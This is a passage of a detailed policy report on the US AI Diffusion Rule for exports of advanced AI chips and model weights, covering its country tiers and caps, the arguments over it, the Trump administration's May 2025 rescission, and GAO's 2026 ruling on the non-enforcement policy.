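# The Trump administration's May 2025 rescission of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule

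## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country and limited how many most countries could receive. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The research firm Kharon reported that the department also told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new regulation removed most of it and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored earlier license requirements.

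### Export licenses and the controls already in place

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A sale that requires a license may still go ahead, depending largely on how BIS reviews the application. BIS normally grants a license under a "presumption of approval" and refuses one under a "presumption of denial." A license exception lets a company ship without an individual license if it meets set conditions. The EAR also cover some goods that never enter the United States, including chips that foreign factories make with US technology or software. This matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make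 most of the chips that the American company Nvidia designs.

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high enough TPP per unit of chip area. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip when the rule came out, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

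The United States already controlled exports of advanced AI chips before the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licenses in October 2022, for shipments to China and to certain blacklisted companies, according to the preamble to the rule, published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A year later, BIS extended the requirement to most of the countries on three of its lists: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). Group D:4 included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, so from then on sellers needed a license for much of the Middle East.

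The 2023 controls also depended on corporate ownership. A seller needed a license for any buyer whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This applied wherever the buyer was located, so selling to a Singapore data center with a parent in Beijing required a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this requirement to November 17, 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement from one section of the EAR to another, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The move later raised doubts about whether the requirement had survived the rescission.

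A buyer in Warsaw or Singapore with no such parent needed no license before 2025. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the rule as a shift from restrictions on China and a few other countries to a framework governing who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where the chips could go and how owners had to secure them.

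### Three groups of countries

BIS's earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from a few governments. BIS said it went much further with this rule because it was now worried about large numbers of chips anywhere. Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips, and Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. The rule therefore required a license for every destination, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees.

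Most accounts describe the rule as creating three tiers of countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, for example, sorts countries into Tiers 1, 2 and 3. The rule's preamble and licensing provisions refer to lists of countries and do not use the word "tier". BIS did use the term in May 2025, when it complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon.

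The rule favored the United States and 18 allies: Canada, five places in the Asia-Pacific region (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against the diversion of technology and whose companies it expected to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. Buyers there could receive chips under a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the list or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exception did not cover buyers whose ultimate parent was outside the list, such as a London company with an ultimate parent in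 Abu Dhabi. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the rule's leniency when it describes no restrictions on chip sales to the 18 allies.

**Arms-embargoed countries.** BIS kept its existing rules for Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would presume denial of license applications for exports to these destinations, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them.

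The remaining countries formed a large middle group that included India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, then deny further applications. Chips that had arrived before 2025 would not count, and chips that failed or left the country would be subtracted from the total. Each application would have to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which tied each request for part of the cap to an actual sale.

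BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if that country's government assured the US government that it would protect the chips. The rule included a list for such countries, which was empty when the rule was published.

Several kinds of shipment fell outside the cap. The most important exception, Low Processing Performance, covered small orders and allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship to the buyer without a distributor and send BIS a certification. Another exception covered chips moving through factories and warehouses, to avoid disrupting the supply chain. BIS also extended an existing exception, for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, to every country outside the arms-embargoed group.

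### Data center authorizations

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply for "validated end user" status. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national versions.

The universal version was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. A single authorization let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, subject to limits on where it put its computing power:

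- no more than 25% of its total could be outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% could be in any single country outside that list;
- a company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half of its total at home.

These shares would have been calculated from the total AI computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A US cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in Poland and up to 250,000 across the whole middle group, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

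The national version was open to companies from the middle group. It applied to one country at a time and gave each company an allowance per country, which grew every quarter until the start of 2027. BIS set the allowances so that the resulting clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

In return, both kinds of validated company accepted extensive conditions, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation. They had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips from D:5 countries, report their chip holdings twice a year and vet staff for ties to D:5 governments. Their server rooms could have no windows, and the companies needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. For national applicants, the guidelines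 also called for an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States.

### What one buyer could have obtained

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. For a cloud company headquartered in Poland that wanted H100s, the country cap would have been about 50,000 chips (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800) and the small-order limit about 1,700 chips (26,900,000 ÷ 15,800).

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s | Counts against Poland's cap? |
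|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million per buyer per calendar year | About 1,700 a year | No |
| Individual license | 790 million for 2025–2027, shared by all licensed buyers in Poland | 50,000 | Yes |
| Individual license after Polish government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion, shared | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National authorization | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, for this company alone | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | No |

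Over three calendar years, the small-order exception would have let the company buy about 5,100 chips without a license. Buying 20,000 would have required a license and used two fifths of what Poland could receive under license through 2027. With national status, the company's allowance would have been about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026. The final allowance would have been about 320,000, which matches the number of advanced chips given in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

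The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), and the H100 is used here only to express those limits as a number of chips. A buyer of more powerful chips would therefore have received fewer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that a company stopped drawing on the country cap once it had validated status, so the cap limited only buyers without that status. Two validated Polish companies could together have held 640,000 H100s in 2027, almost 13 times the country cap.

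Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes chip exports to about 120 countries as capped. Summaries of the rule often wrongly say it banned them. BIS defined this middle group of countries only as those outside the other groups. Small orders from these countries needed no license, and larger ones had a presumption of approval up to the cap. The rule came closest to a ban for a buyer that wanted more than 1,700 chips a year, had no validated status and was in a country that had already filled its allocation.

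The White House added that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough for the exception. That may well be true, but a few very large orders can account for most of the computing power. The rule would have changed little beyond paperwork for a university in the middle group, but it would have determined whether a company could build a large AI data center.

### Model weights

The rule also controlled certain AI models, which no earlier BIS rule had done. A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine its outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of "closed" models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken 10^26 or more mathematical operations.

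A technical note to the rule gives a formula for counting training operations. Training a simple network takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. By that formula, a model with one trillion weights would cross the 10^26-operation threshold at about 17 trillion pieces of data (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26). Operations used in later fine-tuning would also have counted.

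BIS treated the weights much as it treated chips, only more strictly. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could receive them without a license, even at sites in the middle group, if the facility met security standards. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for companies from all other countries, with no allowance for small quantities. It reasoned that stolen weights can spread instantly and are almost impossible to recall. The control also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to the EAR.

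The rule exempted published model weights. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold in January 2025, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule did not restrict access to a model over the internet. A Polish company could have kept using an American chatbot or building products on it, because the weights would have stayed on the provider's servers.

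### Four dates

According to the Government Accountability Office, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, and until January 15, 2026, to meet three sets of requirements on facility, cyber and personnel security for data centers and model weights. Accounts of the rule often confuse these dates, partly because it was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once while the agency is still collecting comments.

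Parts of the rule applied before May 15. BIS began counting licensed exports against the country caps on January 13, and companies could immediately use some of the new license exceptions and authorizations. The comment period also closed on May 15. For goods already in transit on that day, BIS allowed delivery under the old terms until June 16. The Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule on May 13, two days before companies would have had to comply with the worldwide license requirement.

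## The arguments for and against the rule

Companies, think tanks and foreign governments were arguing about the rule by December 2024, weeks before BIS published it, and continued until the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025. Almost all of them wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagreed about whether limiting chip sales to the rest of the world would help.

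### The case for the rule

The Biden administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to influence where the world's largest AI data centers were built. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* quotes the White House as saying that the country must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The White House also feared that adversaries could use advanced AI for harms including offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*.

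The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* cites another motive for the rule: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries with their own foreign policy ambitions were increasingly interested in American AI exports. Under the rule, these countries could get more chips if they accepted security conditions and their governments gave assurances. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists this leverage as one of the rule's three priorities, along with controlling the technology and promoting American products.

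*Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the reasoning for controlling AI through chips. Countries that have the best AI models and can deploy them widely will gain a strategic edge. Training and running those models takes a great deal of computing power, so whoever controls the chips can influence which countries gain that edge.

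The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to tighten it. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), dated April 30, argued that export controls become more effective over time because American chips keep improving while China is limited to older ones. By 2027, it argued, training on older chips could cost ten times as much. Anthropic also supported the rule's limits on foreign computing power because it feared that AI data centers would move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. It noted that the US share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. That figure describes chip factories, which the rule did nothing to bring back, so it supports the point about data centers only by analogy.

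Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule. It sells access to AI models, not chips, so the caps would have cost it no chip sales and might have slowed foreign competitors. It has also accepted some limits on its own business. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in restricted regions such as China from using its services, wherever the companies are based.

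Other analysts were more guarded. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended balancing restrictions with efforts to promote American computing to allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule "sweeping", "interventionist" and possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) thought the rule's rigidity would have held back allies' own AI industries.

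### The case against the rule

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, criticized the rule in a post on the company's blog. Fortune (2025) reported his statement on January 13, the day the White House announced the rule. Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review", and wrote that "this sweeping overreach would impose bureaucratic control" over how American chips, computers and software are designed and marketed worldwide. A week before Trump returned to office, the post also credited his first administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI.

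Nvidia had the most to lose, since Fortune put its share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, at over 80%. Finkle's objection that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs was weak, because the rule largely exempted such chips outside the arms-embargoed countries.

On January 5, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, attacked a leaked draft as "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025). He complained that BIS had consulted nobody and would give companies only 60 days to prepare. The published rule gave them 120 days and opened a comment period. In February, he still wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposed rule (Glueck, 2025, *America Last*).

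Glueck's best argument was against tying the limits on validated companies to each company's total computing power. A company could export more AI chips if it installed more gaming chips in the United States, even though the gaming chips did not make the exports any less dangerous. Glueck compared this to letting a company export more oranges because it had used more apples at home. The formula does make little sense as a measure against smuggling. It better fits the rule's other purpose of keeping most computing power in the United States, because a limit on the share abroad does this however fast the industry grows.

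In the post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards for data centers. The National (2025) reported on the post on February 27. Smith called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" because he argued that customers in the middle group of countries no longer trusted American companies to supply them in future and would look elsewhere. Microsoft had data centers in many of these countries and planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States.

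Some cloud companies stood to lose more than others. The full title of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), includes the phrases "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears". The first phrase suggests that the rule favored Microsoft, which makes the company's opposition to the caps somewhat more credible. The analysis also lists "Malaysia's Stranded Capacity" among the rule's effects.

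Foreign governments objected mainly to their place in the rule's ranking of countries. In January 2025, a statement by two members of the European Commission, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Smith, who had just met Poland's prime minister in Warsaw, wrote that leaders of countries like Poland were asking why the United States had relegated them.

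### The Trump administration's reasons

Officials in the new administration adopted many of these objections and some of their wording. In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They wrote that it placed "burdensome constraints on US companies" and would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" on May 7.

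The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the official reasons for the rescission in a May 13, 2025 press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*. It said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The release gives no estimate of costs or lost sales.

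| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Glueck, Oracle | "highly complex and wildly overbroad" |
| January 13 | Finkle, Nvidia | "sweeping overreach", "bureaucratic control" |
| February 27 | Smith, Microsoft | "overly complex rule" |
| April | Seven Republican senators, via Jenner & Block | "burdensome constraints on US companies" |
| May 7 | BIS spokesperson, via Export Compliance Daily | "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" |
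| May 13 | Bureau of Industry and Security press release | "burdensome new regulatory requirements", "second-tier status" |
| May 13 | Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, in the same release | "ill-conceived and counterproductive" |

Smith called the rule "overly complex" ten weeks before BIS did. BIS may have borrowed the phrase, but it could also have chosen it independently, since the rule was plainly complicated.

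The claim that officials called the rule insulting to allies has weaker support. The word appears in neither the May 7 statement nor the May 13 release. The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs* says that countries felt their second-tier status was "insulting", but the reporter doesn't attribute that description to any official and appears to be paraphrasing the complaint in the May 13 release.

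Value The Markets' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes that complaint to Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, which welcomed the rescission. The wording almost exactly matches the BIS release, so either Regnier was repeating BIS or the article misattributed the agency's words to him.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put more weight on competition. *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (Klimasinska, 2025) reported on May 9 that he had written on X, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go." Days later, at an investment forum in Riyadh, he said that the rule "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology", according to Reuters. The rule did do that, but the Biden administration would have replied that it intended some restriction.

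### Which buyers the caps would have limited

Anthropic and Oracle made opposite complaints about the exception for small orders. Anthropic thought that 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $40 million, was too many to sell without a license. Oracle's Glueck called the exception "almost meaningless".

Part of the difference arises because Glueck was describing the January draft, which by his account counted all sellers' small orders to a country toward a shared cap. The published rule gave every buyer its own annual allowance outside the country cap. The rest comes from the kind of buyer each company had in mind. An allowance of $40 million a year is ample for a university or hospital but far too little for a company building large data centers.

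Large American cloud companies had more room to expand under the rule than they implied. Smith's example of a threatened market was Poland, where Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion. Even if Microsoft had spent the entire sum on H100s, at Anthropic's price of about $23,500 each, it would have bought about 30,000 chips, well below Poland's cap of about 50,000 for individual licenses. With validated status, Microsoft could have avoided that cap and placed up to 7% of its total computing power in Poland. If computing power was roughly proportional to spending, that share would have equaled $5.6 billion of Microsoft's $80 billion budget, eight times the cost of the expansion.

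Glueck also calculated that the 25% limit for the whole middle group, divided by the 7% limit for any one country, would allow about three and a half countries. He concluded that most countries would receive no chips from validated American companies. This does not follow, because three and a half is only the number of countries that could have received the maximum. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could instead have put 2,500 in each of 100 countries. The limits did not require companies to exclude smaller markets, though those markets might still have lost out because companies prefer to build a few large sites.

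Glueck wrote in an earlier post, on January 5, that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that left allied markets largely open and presumed approval for exports elsewhere up to the caps.

The caps would have mattered most to companies and governments in the middle group that wanted their own very large data centers. They would also have mattered to anyone planning several years ahead, because newer, more powerful chips would have used up the country cap faster. Smith's point about confidence is therefore stronger than the Polish example. At a Senate hearing in May, he said the rule signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us", according to Value The Markets.

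### Chinese chips as an alternative

Opponents warned that restricted buyers would turn to China. Smith cited the precedent of 5G telecommunications, where Chinese suppliers had expanded rapidly a decade earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) mentioned drones, where Chinese models arguably spread worldwide after the United States limited its own exports. Sacks later made the same argument about the United Arab Emirates, telling an interviewer that restrictions would "push them into the arms of China", according to PC Gamer.

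In both precedents, China had products to sell, but it had much less to offer in AI chips in 2025. The law firm Steptoe wrote after the rescission that China's most advanced chip was four years behind the American equivalent and that the country's total computing capacity was about a tenth of America's. Chinese AI companies were short of chips, so large-scale exports would have taken hardware away from developers such as DeepSeek, whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention in January.

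Both sides cited DeepSeek. Glueck said that its R1 model showed how much a company could do with weaker chips, and that buyers could compensate by using more of them. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had openly called chip restrictions its main constraint and needed two to four times as much power for similar results. These claims are compatible, because weaker chips can produce similar results at a higher cost if enough of them are available, though in 2025 they were scarce.

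Nvidia replied to Anthropic that China has half of the world's AI researchers and experts "at every layer of the AI stack", according to Times of Ahmedabad (2025), a blog that reposts news. Researchers still need chips, so if China already has the talent, its supply of computing power matters more.

A longer-term version of the warning is harder to dismiss. Glueck admitted that Chinese alternatives "may be inferior for now" but argued that unmet demand abroad would give Chinese manufacturers the money to improve. This assumes that a lack of money held them back. In his own post, Glueck credited controls on chip manufacturing with frustrating China's attempts to become self-sufficient, and foreign customers could not have supplied the missing equipment.

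The Trump administration also made Chinese chips riskier to buy. On the day it announced the rescission, BIS warned that even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission, as Kharon explained. A company in the middle group that turned to Huawei would have risked American penalties.

Chinese supply may have improved since 2025, which would make the warning more serious now. But the administration has become more willing to take the risk. In November 2026 it required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. All five countries had been in the middle group.

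### How much smuggling is documented

BIS gave diversion risks as its reason for the new requirements on those five countries. Smuggling had also been central to the argument in 2025. Anthropic referred to documented cases "involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips" and described smugglers hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs with live lobsters. These anecdotes are little help in estimating how many chips were smuggled. At Anthropic's price, $200 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, or about a sixth of the rule's cap for one country. This is a minimum for the total trade because it leaves out undetected smuggling, and Anthropic's post doesn't show how much larger the total might be.

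Glueck called the worries about diversion "unfounded", arguing that companies control their supply chains tightly and that very large data centers use too much power to be hidden. This reasonably describes chips that Oracle or Microsoft owns and operates, because the customer never physically possesses them, but not chips sold outright to a little-known company in a third country. Anthropic had raised the problem of such sales, saying that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies abroad.

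The rule might not have stopped them either. Each corporate group shared one allowance for small orders, but ten shell companies that hid their common owner could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year without a license. Anthropic therefore asked BIS to lower the limit, and it also wanted more money for enforcement.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centers instead of smuggling them. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its November 2026 regulation as a response to such arrangements in third countries. Smith had acknowledged part of this problem in February 2025, when he praised the Diffusion Rule's conditions for keeping adversaries from using advanced AI services.

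The Trump administration has thus accepted one of the main premises of the rule it rescinded, that China obtains American computing power through third countries. FDD had warned in May 2025 that the rescission would probably let China exploit existing gaps in the controls. This premise supports requiring licenses for places where diversion is likely, but it is a much weaker justification for caps on Switzerland or Portugal. Some of the evidence is also unsettled. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

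### The European Union's single market

The 18 allies included ten of the 27 EU countries. The European Parliament (2025) listed the other 17 before a debate in February. Its members said the rule divided member states into tiers and challenged the functioning of the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely.

They were right about advanced chips. A German company could have received H100s in Berlin under the exception for allies, but would have needed a license or another exception to move them to its own site in Warsaw. A company headquartered in Poland could not have used the exception for allies even in Berlin. Virkkunen and Šefčovič had noticed this and objected to restrictions on certain member states "and their companies".

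BIS had chosen the allies partly for their measures against diversion, and other governments could have raised their chip caps by giving assurances. Anthropic wanted to go further by letting countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements with the United States. Under either approach, Poland would still have had less access than Germany unless the list of allies changed.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* predicted that the rule would hinder data center construction in Poland and cause tension within the EU. It also said that countries in the middle group might have to import the most advanced AI models. The rule would have affected everyday cloud services less, since a Polish company could still have rented H100s in Germany for most purposes, though not to train the most advanced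 models.

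## What Commerce did in May 2025 and what legal effect it had

On May 7, 2025, the press reported that the Commerce Department was preparing to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officially announced the plan in a press release on May 13. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, had instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. Only Kessler's instruction had an immediate effect. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that BIS gave no timetable for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

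### Two versions of the press release

BIS published the release as a web page dated May 13, with a link to a PDF dated May 12. The PDF's file name begins with "05.07", which suggests officials had a draft by May 7, when the first reports appeared.

The two versions differ in two places. In the PDF, Commerce "initiated" a rescission, and BIS stated that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. On the web page, Commerce "announced" a rescission, and BIS warned only of "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", meaning Chinese AI chips.

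The PDF probably preserves the original wording. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quoted the phrase "anywhere in the world" on May 13. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used the word "initiated" and added on May 16 that BIS had published an updated release. The following week, The Japan Times reported that the Commerce Department had removed "anywhere in the world" and that China had accused the Trump administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva. BIS may have softened the sentence for diplomatic reasons, but the new wording was also closer to the guidance the release summarized.

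### The three guidance documents

In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS presumed that General Prohibition 10 covered Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. The prohibition bars anyone from buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS reasoned that a Chinese chip designer had probably needed one US license to send its designs to a factory and another to get the finished chips back, so without those licenses the chips were probably illegal from the start.

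A buyer could check with its supplier that the licenses existed, and BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test it. These provisions make the guidance only slightly milder than the PDF's unqualified statement. Crowell & Moring still told clients in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) that the guidance prohibited everyone from using the chips.

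The second document, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered American chips in foreign data centers. A seller might need a license if it knew that a data center would use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same test applied to data centers transferring chips they already had and to Americans who helped with the training. It would not have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant. The press release had announced a warning about both training and inference (running a finished model), but the policy statement covers only training.

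BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs of smuggling and seven checks for sellers. The signs include a customer with a residential address and a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling. BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

None of this replaced the rule's country caps or its worldwide license requirement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) judged the anti-diversion guidance less effective because it was not binding.

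### Whether the announcement rescinded the rule

In May 2025, BIS said only that it would publish a regulation rescinding the rule, and it did not publish one until November 2026. Many early reports nevertheless treated the rule as already rescinded. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) wrote that the department "has rescinded" it. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump administration officially rescinds Biden’s AI diffusion rules*, and Crowell & Moring's client alert both used the phrase "formally rescinded".

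On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announced rescission was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

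Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only started rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete. GAO accepted this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, May 12, 2026). It knew of no steps that Commerce had taken toward a repeal, so the planned rescission was not yet a final action that GAO could assess under the act.

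GAO considered the non-enforcement policy separately. The act covers agency statements that apply in the future and implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, except those aimed at particular parties and some on internal matters. Kessler's instruction fit this definition because BIS had announced it, it applied to every company subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and it reversed the previous administration's policy.

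Commerce objected that the instruction was not final either, citing a 2018 appeals court ruling on when an agency's action is final enough to challenge in court. GAO answered that Congress's power to review rules does not depend on when a private party can sue. It added that Commerce had not asked for comments on the instruction or identified any later step that would settle the matter.

Commerce's other argument was stronger. The act exempts rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders, and GAO had applied this exemption to enforcement decisions before. Its decision compared the policy with several earlier cases:

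| Agency action | Effect on people or companies outside the agency | Did it have to go to Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal entry | Illegal entry was already an offense | No |
| Homeland Security's termination of a program that returned migrants to Mexico | Existing law still determined who could be admitted | No |
| Education Department's 12-month transition for student loan borrowers | Payments remained due and interest accrued | No |
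| Credit union regulator's withdrawal of a reporting requirement | Certain credit unions no longer had to report income from overdraft fees | Yes |
| BIS's non-enforcement policy | Licensing and reporting requirements stopped operating in practice | Yes |

The student loan case closely resembles this one, because exporters' obligations also remained legally in force, as GAO stressed. But borrowers knew that penalties would return after 12 months, while BIS had set aside an entire rule with no end date. Commerce also weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling the policy an internal matter.

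### What the decision could not compel

GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect, but GAO could not make Commerce submit it or make BIS start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 18, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate has previously accepted this in place of an agency's submission, allowing members to propose a resolution of disapproval. Such a resolution would still have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

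The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the decision that BIS had not submitted the policy, according to GAO, and had not indicated whether it would. The formal repeal in November 2026 left Congress little reason to pursue the matter.

In Pillsbury's view, the rule was still law, and neither the press release nor anything else had validly excused companies from following it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so a company that shipped chips without a required license in June 2025 could face one until June 2030, during the next president's term. The company could respond that BIS had publicly announced it would not enforce the rule, but Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

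### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

The most serious dispute over the non-enforcement policy began in late May 2026 and concerned the 2023 license requirement for chip buyers whose ultimate parent company is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

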